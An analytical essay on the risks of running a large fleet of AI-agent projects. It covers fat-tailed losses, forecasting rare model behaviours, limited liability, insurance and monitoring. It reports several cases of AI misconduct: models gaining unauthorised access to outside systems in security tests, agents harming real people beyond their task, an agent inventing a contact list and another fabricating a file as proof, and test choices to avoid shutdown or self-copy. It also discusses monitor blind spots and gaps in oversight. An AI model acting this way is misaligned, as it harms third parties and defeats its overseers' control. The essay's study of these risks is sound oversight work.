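Moving from Plan A to Plan B, which has a hundred times as many projects, makes a very large loss about a tenth as likely if a is 1.5, but about five times as likely if a is 0.65. The size of the loss at a given small probability scales with the number of projects, n, as n^(1/a − 1), so with a at 0.65 that loss would be about 12 times as large under Plan B. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) sets out this scaling rule in its discussion of diversification.

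This undermines the earlier counterexample, in which Plan B was safer because damage shrank in proportion to project size. That holds only if the tail index is above 1. If damage doesn't shrink with project size at all, Plan B is more dangerous whatever the tail index.

Some relevant losses have an estimated tail index below 1. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite studies that put the index at 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for detected fraud in firms. An agent with access to data or payments could plausibly cause either kind of loss, but the estimates aren't based on losses caused by AI agents. Some evidence also favors small projects. Chen and Wang cite research in which cost overruns on information technology projects have a tail index of 1 or less, and a $200 project with a firm spending cap can't overrun.

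The result is reversed for gains. Chen and Wang explain that anyone who prefers more money to less should spread their bets as widely as possible when profits follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less, but should not spread them at all when losses follow that distribution. If a firm's projects have extremely fat tails on both sides, the reasons for and against running many of them are therefore both at their strongest.

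Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, show that spreading risks can be harmful even when losses have an upper limit, as any firm's do, if that limit is high enough. The limit has to be higher when there are more risks, so with a fixed limit, spreading can be harmful across a few risks and helpful across many. A firm that cares about the size of every loss, and not only about the chance of passing some disaster level, would generally still gain from spreading losses that have a limit.

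That makes limits on access more valuable than they first appear. If no small project can do more than $10,000 of damage, a $1 million loss requires at least a hundred projects to cause harm at once, which almost never happens by coincidence. But the shared fault in the earlier example would cause about a hundred such harms, so a firm needs to limit both the damage each project can do and the number of projects that one fault can affect. According to Ibragimov and Walden's *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, when shared shocks and extremely fat tails occur together, spreading risk is still the worse choice if every risk is available to spread across.

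### Estimating failures too rare to test

All of this depends on the risk per project, which the firm doesn't know and can find only slowly through ordinary testing. If the true risk is 0.1%, the firm has a 90% chance of running 100 test projects without seeing harm. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 independent test projects with no harm, three times as many projects as Plan B runs.

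Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information from each test. Instead of recording only whether a model misbehaves in response to a query, they estimate the probability that it would, by sampling many answers or reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. A query that produces a safe answer this time may have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful one, or a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the difference is informative even if no harmful answer ever appears. If the queries have probabilities p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

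1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

This is the same formula that gave Plan B's 63%, except that each query has its own risk. The total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous.

The method then uses the riskiest test queries to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. Jones and his co-authors convert each query's probability of producing harm, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a threshold tends to fall in a straight line as the threshold rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose one test query in 10 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and one in 100 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 0.2% for the worst query in 1,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 10,000.

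The researchers tested this on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from older Anthropic models. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

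A second set of tests is closer to a firm's own use of agents. The researchers gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The predicted probability of the worst choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 points when the bad choice was not the more likely one in any test query. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

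These forecasts are much better than a guess, but an error by a factor of ten still matters a great deal to Plan B. If the average risk per project is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the chance of at least one harm falls from 63% to about 10%. If it is 1%, harm is practically certain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* covers only predictions for query sets up to a thousand times the size of the test set, and it assumes the later queries are the same kind as the test queries.

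That last assumption can fail badly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts flagged as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. Such forecasts are likely to be too low whenever real use includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test set lacks. A firm that tests 100 projects, none of which can issue refunds, learns little about the one project in 500 that can. Plan B covers many subjects and keeps adding new ones, so it is especially likely to meet situations that its tests missed.

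Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They split the training tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, then train the model so that its results on the small set predict its worst results on the large one. This cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated world with rare traps. The training also lowered the worst-case risk, so the models didn't become predictable by becoming more dangerous. A firm that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can make its tests more representative by including the rare projects with the widest access.

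## Who bears the loss when a project does damage

Under limited liability, someone who pays $100 for shares in a company can lose no more than that $100. If the company can't fully pay its creditors or the people it has harmed, they can't claim the rest from its shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, note that a bank that lends the company $100 has the same protection. A venture investor can therefore back a thousand start-ups knowing the maximum loss on each.

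A firm that runs a thousand projects itself can lose far more than it spent on them. If one project leaks a client's records, the client can claim against everything the firm owns. The premise that a failed project loses only the money put into it therefore holds for an investor in start-ups but not for Plan B. The firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the victims bear any harm beyond that amount. A firm that expects others to bear part of the harm has less reason to prevent it.

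### When a firm can't pay for all the harm

Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court judgment in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. An injurer who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so takes no more care than if the harm were $30,000. Suppose that x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident with that much care, L is the harm and y is what the injurer owns. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

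x + p(x) × L

But an injurer who doesn't mind risk, and who is liable for any harm, minimises

x + p(x) × y

When y is less than L, the injurer takes too little care, and if y is low enough, none at all.

In the earlier supervision model, with staff time at $100 an hour, a project that could do $200,000 of harm warrants 4.6 hours of supervision. A firm that owns only $20,000 would give it 2.3 hours, which raises the chance of harm from 0.05% to 0.5%. The firm saves about $140 per project on average, and its potential victims' average loss rises by about $810.

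Shavell found that judgment-proof injurers also take on too many risky activities. An electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant whose expected harm outweighs its benefits, because an accident could cause billions of dollars of harm and the company would pay for only a small part of it.

The incentive also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Negligence gives poorer firms a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care frees them from liability. In the example, a firm with about $74,000 would choose the full 4.6 hours under a negligence rule, but would need $200,000 to make the same choice under strict liability. The negligence rule works only if a court can tell how much supervision an AI project should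 have had and how much it got.

### Hazardous work that moved to small firms

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company owned by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and emissions from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined the small company $3.8 million, but it was worth $32 and never paid. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) cites the case as a well-known example of risky work moving to a firm with almost nothing to lose.

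Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same pattern across the American economy, studying hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure. A company that expects large claims has a reason to put its assets out of reach, and the delay gives it time to do so. Their regression showed that the entry of small firms into hazardous industries rose relative to the general trend between 1967 and 1980. According to Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies moving risky work outside the firm. In a book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins connect the change with new liability rules in the early 1970s.

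Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, accept the finding but point out that the study doesn't report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones and how many were independent. A subsidiary can shield its parent's assets while the parent keeps full control, whereas an independent contractor makes its own decisions about safety.

Alberini and Austin tested the idea on injuries from chemical spills between 1987 and 1995, when some American states had strict liability for cleaning up pollution and others used a negligence rule. They found that strict liability reduced injuries once they accounted for states with serious spills being more likely to adopt it. Before that adjustment, they found about 40% more injuries under strict liability, even after allowing for fixed differences between states. In states with strict liability,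 a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. Under negligence, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead.

This fits the idea that strict liability pushes dangerous work towards small firms, though the data only show where injuries happened, not who handed work to whom. According to the abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number hadn't necessarily grown.

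Oil companies, by contrast, contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill increased their liability, according to *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002). Brooks argues that a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, which can create extra liability costs that outweigh the benefit of passing the risk on. Researchers also dispute whether companies in general are shielding more of their assets. In *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, Schwarcz describes a reply by the law professor James White, who found no sign in the data that they were. Liability can move hazardous work out of a company, but it doesn't always do so, and a large company that expects to be sued anyway has good reason to keep the work in-house.

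### A separate company for every project

New York's taxi owners used a similar method in the 1990s. As Che and Spier describe, most of the city's 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance, and the main asset was the licence, or medallion, worth about $275,000. Owners of large fleets divided them into companies with two or three medallions each, and often borrowed heavily against the medallions. A pedestrian who won in court might collect almost nothing. In a famous 1966 case, a court refused to hold the owner of one such group of companies responsible merely because each company had too few assets.

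A firm could do the same with AI projects. Suppose it splits $1 million equally among 1,000 companies, one for each project. If one project does $100,000 of harm, an undivided firm would have to pay all of it, but the project's company can pay only $1,000. If a fault in the model the projects share makes 100 of them do $10,000 of harm each, the undivided firm loses its whole $1 million. The 100 separate companies lose $100,000 in total, and the owner keeps the other $900,000.

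Companies with little to lose would also supervise less. In the earlier model, supervision at $100 an hour is worth paying for only if the firm could lose more than $2,000. A company with only $1,000 to lose would therefore leave its agent unsupervised, even if the agent could do $200,000 of harm. An unsupervised project has a 5% chance of doing that harm, so the average harm is $10,000, of which the company pays $50. If the project earns $800 on average after agent costs, the owner still wants to run it.

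Agents make this structure easier in one way, because an AI project can rent its model and computing power and own almost nothing, whereas a taxi company has to own a medallion. But each company needs registration and accounts, and if those cost $300, they would more than double the total cost of a $200 project. A firm would therefore be more likely to set up a few separate companies for its riskiest projects than a thousand for all of them.

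A project company might also close before anyone discovers its mistakes. Hansmann and Kraakman note that state laws commonly let victims pursue a dissolved company's shareholders for three to five years, up to the amount those shareholders received from it. That is long enough to discover a deleted database, but perhaps not a design fault in a building. None of these studies covers AI, so they show only that owners have used such structures when doing so was profitable.

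### When checking costs more than the work

A firm may skimp on checking even if it never sets up a special company. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that agents will make this increasingly common. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result is much harder to reduce because it depends on human time and experience. Agents can therefore come to do more than people can afford to check. In what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and using it unchecked becomes "privately rational".

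Suppose a market report costs $1,000 to produce and $200 to check, but is worth only $150 to a firm, so the firm doesn't produce it. If agents cut the cost of production to $10, the firm earns $140 by producing the report unchecked but loses $60 if it pays for checking. Suppose an unchecked report also does an average of $300 of harm to other people, and the firm ends up paying $50 of that. The firm still earns $90, but the firm and the people harmed have a combined loss of $160.

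Cheaper production matters less for work that was already worth checking. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost and the loss it prevents, and neither changes when the work gets cheaper. The exception is a firm short of staff time, as under Plan B, where cheaper projects raise the cost of each hour of checking.

The argument also holds only if the firm doesn't pay for all of the harm. If it had to pay the full $300, it would lose $160 on every unchecked report and stop producing them. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms pay for rare, large losses. They also want governments to treat the means of verification as public goods.

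The most doubtful assumption is that checking will stay expensive. Anthropic's automated check, for example, already catches far more dangerous commands than people do. If software could check the report and remove the harm for $20, the firm would earn $120 from the checked version and only $90 from the unchecked one. It would choose to check even without a change in the law.

Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the checker and the agent share blind spots. Evidence that different models often choose the same wrong answer supports this. Shared blind spots make a check less valuable, but it still has some value, and how much depends on the fault. Anthropic's check, for example, would let through a report based on the wrong question. The prediction is therefore most convincing for long, open-ended projects, where nobody has a reliable test,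 and least convincing for work such as software with thorough tests.

Catalini and colleagues also expect human checkers to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents are taking over, and experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. They argue that verification already limits the use of AI, because the first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. But early models could do little else well, which is another explanation for that pattern.

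### What insurers are refusing to cover

Insurance could pay victims when a firm can't, but the firms with the fewest assets have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends 70% of the premium on harm they would never have had to pay for. Someone who doesn't mind risk won't buy the policy.

A firm may already have some cover for losses caused by AI without knowing it, because many policies for general liability or professional mistakes neither explicitly include nor exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" coverage, and they had the same problem with computer attacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, required insurers to state whether their policies covered losses from such attacks, starting with part of their property business.

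Insurers have been filing exclusions for AI since late 2025. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, now has two exclusion forms for general liability policies, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48. The first removes cover for harm "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. A firm that renews its policy with such a form attached may have to pay for a false advertisement written by an agent, even if the policy would have covered one written by an employee.

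Other insurers are selling cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured against declines in model accuracy since 2018, and newer products cover invented facts or intellectual property disputes. Leung and colleagues found 14 products and endorsements that offer some AI cover. They relied on public descriptions, including marketing, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit.

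### Thousands of claims from one fault

Insurers can afford to pay large claims if the claims are mostly independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about 100 a year and will rarely receive more than 130. But a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the one truly new problem in insuring AI, and quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who fears "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from an AI provider's mistake.

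*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If the three have equal shares, about 2,700 of the 10,000 customers use each one. A fault that led all of those customers to claim would cost the insurer $2.7 billion, 27 times its average annual losses. Most faults would affect only some of them, but if one in ten of those customers claimed, that would still add 270 claims to the usual 100.

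The report also suggests that insurers underestimate their exposure. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is loose because the surveys put different questions to different groups, and a business without a mature system may still manage the risk adequately.

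Past claims are a poor guide to prices when the technology changes so fast. By the report's estimate, the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so two-year-old claims come from agents that could handle tasks only about one sixty-fourth as long. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to set prices partly by testing each customer's agents. Their plan has eight parts:

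- a shared database of incidents
- models of catastrophes that hit many customers at once
- technical standards
- clearer contracts
- better assessment of customers
- pricing
- continuous monitoring
- handling of incidents and claims

They think cover worth billions of dollars per company is possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For disasters too large for ordinary insurance, they suggest a fund shared by the leading AI developers, bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. Trout works for a company that insures AI and would benefit from a larger market, although the other contributors include academics and staff of established insurers.

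For now, the report advises insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model provider. The exclusion may be necessary to keep insurers solvent, but it leaves Plan B uninsured against a shared fault that could make a hundred of its projects do harm at once. Insurance would mainly protect the firm against separate accidents, which are already fairly predictable across a large group of projects.

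### Insurers as outside supervisors

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout and colleagues also cite a project that pooled medical malpractice claims, used them to develop better practices and helped sharply reduce deaths. They recommend that AI insurers require regular tests and work with model providers to monitor customers' safeguards.

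In Shavell's model, a fully insured customer takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe that care and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't observe it, the customer takes none, because being careful doesn't lower the premium. Agents should be easier to observe than people, since software can record every action an agent takes. But the record of a human approval doesn't show whether the person read what they approved.

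An insurer would also have to keep the cost of assessing Plan B low. If each project has a 0.1% chance of causing $50,000 of harm, the fair premium is $50, and half an hour of an underwriter's time on each project, at $100 an hour, would double it. The insurer would probably assess the firm's tools, permissions and standard instructions once, and charge more for the few projects with unusual access. That assessment could give the firm's thousand projects some expert review that its own staff don't have time to do.

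### Reputation, contracts and the law

A firm can lose future business as well as its assets. Suppose the firm with $20,000 also expects $180,000 of profit from later work, which it would lose after a serious accident. The firm then has $200,000 to lose and will choose the full 4.6 hours of supervision. This works if customers hear about the accident and know who caused it. A company set up for one project has no later work to lose, though its owner might.

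Customers can also protect themselves through contracts, for example by asking a parent company to guarantee its subsidiary's debts or by demanding proof of insurance. A stranger, such as the pedestrian hit by a taxi, has no chance before the accident to negotiate such terms or find out how many medallions the taxi company owns.

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, argues that these private checks are usually enough, because insurers, lenders and managers already keep companies from taking risks at other people's expense. He doubts that many victims go unpaid. He also cites research showing that share prices in California didn't rise when the state introduced limited liability around 1930, as they should have if it let shareholders pass costs on to others. But New York's taxi victims and the unpaid Kepone fine are examples of the unpaid losses he sees little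 sign of. The share-price evidence also comes from companies large enough to have traded shares, so it applies less to a company with $1,000.

Where private checks fail, the law could require each company to hold minimum assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out people with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile. If every project company had to hold $50,000 to cover a possible $50,000 harm, Plan B would need $50 million. Compulsory insurance at the fair premium would cost $50,000 in total, a quarter of Plan B's budget, and would still make the firm count the harm to others when deciding how many projects to start.

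Hansmann and Kraakman would go further and make shareholders pay for the harm in proportion to their shares. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would instead hold whoever controls a company liable for the harm it does, so splitting a thousand projects among a thousand companies would not protect their owner. Even then, as Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge, victims could collect only until the owner went bankrupt.

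## Monitoring a fleet of agents

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm, but a firm can deal only with problems it notices. If it runs ten projects, the person in charge of each one can usually tell when something has gone wrong, but if it runs a thousand, nobody sees more than a small part of what the agents do. The firm then needs monitoring, which means systematically recording and checking agents' actions, using people or software. Some problems are also visible only across the whole fleet. For example, if 1,000 agents each email the same customer once, the customer gets 1,000 emails even though every project looks fine on its own.

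### An inventory of agents

A firm can't check agents it doesn't know about, so it needs a list of every running agent, with the model and version it uses, the data and tools it can reach, the date it should stop and the person responsible for it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identity, linked to a named owner. If 50 agents share one password and one of them deletes a file, the log won't show which agent did it. The firm also can't cut off that agent without cutting off the other 49.

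The list has to cover agents that other agents start. If a planning agent launches five helpers and the firm then shuts the planner down, the helpers may keep running unsupervised. Office software also increasingly includes agents by default. A project's customers and suppliers may use their own agents, which the firm can't inspect or stop.

An agent's real access can differ from what is in its project plan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have got online, and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth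 more than half a year after it happened, in a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that it had overlooked.

A firm should therefore test what each agent can access. A program can do this at launch by trying to open a website or database that should be off limits to the agent. Software can fill in most of the other entries too. Naming an owner is easy but may achieve little, because under Plan B two people would each own 500 projects.

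### What audits can find

Call one run of an agent, from its instructions to its final result, an episode. Suppose the firm audits a random share q of its episodes, m of them are bad, and the auditor recognises every bad one. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m

| Share audited | 1 bad episode | 10 bad episodes | 100 bad episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
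| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

Random audits are good at finding common faults but poor at finding isolated ones. In the earlier example of a shared fault, 100 of Plan B's 1,000 projects cause harm together. Auditing 3% of the projects takes seven and a half hours at 15 minutes each, and has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the harmful ones. If only one project is bad, the same audits have a 3% chance of finding it. If auditors recognise only half of the bad episodes they read, the chance of catching the shared fault falls from 95% to 78%.

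An audit usually comes after the damage, so its main use is to show the firm what to fix before the next batch.

To be 95% confident that harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000, the firm needs ten times as many clean audits as the 3,000 clean tests it needed for 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of n clean audits in a row is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

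Plan B produces 1,000 episodes a quarter, so it would need seven and a half years to reach 30,000, and auditing them would take 7,500 hours. If one episode proves harmful, the number required rises to about 47,000. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and that the agents stay the same. A new model can have new faults, so much of the old evidence no longer applies when the firm switches models.

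Most projects don't need such strong evidence. If a harm costs $10,000, a rate of 1 in 10,000 adds $1 to the average cost of a project. If it costs $10 million, the same rate adds $1,000, which is more than the $800 the average small project earns in the earlier example. For projects that could do that much damage, the firm will usually do better to remove the agents' dangerous access than to spend years proving they don't misuse it.

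The same arithmetic limits a proposal for approving general-purpose agents. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system when they can't list everything it might do. One alternative the researchers raise is to treat an agent somewhat like an apprentice and let evidence of its reliability build up over time. That could work for ordinary mistakes, which show up within a few dozen episodes, but a firm can't wait long enough to see the rarest harms.

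### When most alarms are false

Software can check every action instead of a sample, but the firm has to review the alarms it raises. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and ten of those million actions are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The table shows how the workload depends on the false-alarm rate if a person needs three minutes per alarm.

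| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 5 |

The workload in the middle row requires more than six people working full time. The 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for its automated approval check would produce 4,000 false alarms a day.

A thousand false alarms a day among 1,000 agents is one per agent. Whether that matters depends on what an alarm does. If it only blocks the action and the agent finds another way to do its job, the firm may hardly notice. But if a person has to investigate each alarm, the system fails within a day, or the reviewers start dismissing alarms without reading them.

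A second automated check can reduce the number of alarms people have to review. If it keeps 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, people are left with about eight true alarms and ten false ones. Reviewing them takes under an hour. But the two checks together miss about two of the ten harmful actions instead of one.

After it found the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much wider search in two stages. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Its model Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

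This is reassuring, but less so than it might seem from the huge number. The search found all four known incidents, but even a method that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The staff who designed the search already knew about the four incidents, and a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots.

A firm can measure how much its detector misses by testing it on known cases. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a monitor to catch models cheating in tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated the misses using examples of cheating identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some attempts, the institute treats its counts as minimums. A firm that confirms nine alarms should likewise assume that more than nine harmful actions occurred.

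### Where people should look

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as a matter of allocating attention, whereas older software needed only commands. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that the harm an agent could do grows with its access and the stakes of its task. A firm with a thousand projects can easily allocate attention by budget, because its accounts already list what each project costs, but those figures don't measure access or stakes.

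Suppose the firm sets aside 150 of its 1,000 staff hours for supervision and runs 850 projects instead of 1,000. Fifty of the projects can reach customer records and could each do $200,000 of damage. The other 800 could each do $2,000. Every project costs $200, so dividing the supervision time by budget gives each one about 11 minutes. The earlier supervision model assumes that an unsupervised project has a 5% chance of causing harm and that each hour of supervision removes 63% of the remaining risk. Under those assumptions, the expected loss is about $486,000. If the firm instead spends 2.5 hours on each of the 50 dangerous projects and none on the rest, the expected loss falls to about $121,000, and 25 hours are left over.

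The firm should spend those 25 hours auditing a random sample of the 800 projects it considers safe, because it may have sorted some of them wrongly. At 15 minutes per audit, it can check 100 projects. If 16 of the 800 can reach customer records, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. Random audits also let the firm estimate how common problems are. If two of the 100 have a problem, the true rate among the 800 is probably between 0.2% and 7%. The firm can't estimate this rate by auditing suspicious projects, because it chose those projects expecting trouble.

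Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum review load per person. When the queue exceeds it, the firm adds reviewers, slows the agents down or pauses the least important ones. A drawback is that the number of reviewers then limits the size of the fleet. The policy can also fail without anyone noticing if managers raise the maximum whenever the queue gets long.

The firm can test whether reviewers are still alert by slipping known errors into their queue. Suppose it plants 20 and the reviewers catch 12, or 60%, along with six real problems. There were then probably about ten real problems, of which they missed four. With only 20 planted errors, the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 17. Planted errors take up reviewers' time, but they give people something to find in a queue where almost everything is harmless. They have to resemble real errors, or the reviewers will learn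 to spot the tests.

### Measures that cover the whole fleet

Some warning signs are visible only across many projects. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of a failed login on a given day, so a fleet of 1,000 averages about ten a day. If 30 agents fail to log in on the same day, no single project looks unusual, but chance alone would produce that many failures less than once in a million days. Somebody may have changed a setting, or an update may have introduced a fault.

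To see such patterns, the firm needs to keep records from all its projects in one place and in the same format. That place then holds information from every client, which makes it a target for thieves. Looking for many patterns also turns up some that are coincidences. A firm that checks 1,000 measures a day, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, gets one false alarm a day on average. A fault present in every project from the start will look normal, because the firm has no fault-free period to compare it with.

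A fleet can do serious damage even if every agent stays within its own limit. If each agent may refund up to $500 and a bad update makes all 1,000 wrongly refund the full amount, the firm loses $500,000. A fleet-wide limit of $10,000 an hour would cap the loss at $20,000 if the firm took two hours to notice. The firm could set similar limits on other actions that it can't undo, such as sending emails or deleting files that have no backup.

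The limit may make customers with good claims wait for refunds at busy times. Every agent also has to check the same counter before it acts. If the counter breaks, the firm must choose between stopping all refunds and running without a limit. The limit also doesn't cover any action that the firm has wrongly classed as reversible.

A firm can stagger updates by giving a new model or instruction template to a few projects first, just as it can start projects in batches. If a fault would cause harm in 10% of a firm's 1,000 projects, a first group of 29 has a 95% chance of revealing it, with harm in about three projects instead of 100. If the fault would affect only one project in a thousand, the first group has a 3% chance of revealing it. The firm may also update the remaining projects before slow problems appear, such as a wrong invoice that customers notice a month later. Running two versions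 side by side takes extra work, and a slow rollout is dangerous when the update fixes a security hole.

Having another company's model check the work makes shared mistakes less likely, but it can be expensive. A checker that reads everything the first model read, at the same price per token, could nearly double the bill. Muse Ember's price is one eightieth of Fable 5.2's, so using it as the checker would add about $2.50 to a $200 project run on Fable 5.2, but a weaker model will probably miss more mistakes.

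Mixing models doesn't prevent every shared error. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A checker from another company would have helped only if it had opened the file. The firm can require checkers to do this, and can label files that agents have created so that other agents don't mistake them for evidence.

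### Stopping everything

If a fault is spreading through the fleet, somebody has to be able to stop all the agents at once. Sending each one an order to stop isn't enough. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of not receiving or obeying the order, ten will keep running on average. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop order to one agent also reach every agent it has started, and that each agent have a time limit, so that any the order misses will shut down later. A firm can also cancel the agents' passwords centrally, which takes away their access even if the programs are still running.

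Stopping the fleet can itself do damage, for example by interrupting a payment after the money has left one account but before the records show it in another. Suppose an emergency stop costs $5,000 in lost work and repairs, and would prevent a $500,000 loss if the alarm is real. Stopping the fleet is then worthwhile when the chance of a real alarm is above 1%. In the example with a million actions a day, an ordinary alarm is real only 0.9% of the time, so a firm that stopped everything for each alarm would lose money and get no work done. Pausing a single project might cost only $5, so it is worth doing at a far lower probability. The firm should therefore pause one project for an ordinary alarm and stop the whole fleet only when there are signs of a shared fault, such as several confirmed harms within an hour.

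In a small number of UK AISI's security tests, agents with internet access acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk security tests and, before resuming them, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on October 1, 2026, that it could resume most of its testing. A firm can pause one category of work like this only if its inventory shows which agents belong to that category.

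The firm also has to practise stopping its agents. A drill shows which agents kept running, which passwords still worked and whether the person on duty had the authority to order the stop. If each drill costs half as much as a real stop, four a year cost $10,000 in the example. A drill on a small test fleet is cheaper, but it won't show whether the system can cancel 1,000 passwords at once.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

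Monitoring is hard for outsiders to evaluate, even when a large AI company does it. Anthropic's staff use its unreleased models heavily for engineering work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both monitoring that reviews records after these agents have acted and measures that block an action before it happens. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company rated the risk of serious harm from models acting against its intentions as "low", up from "very low" in February.

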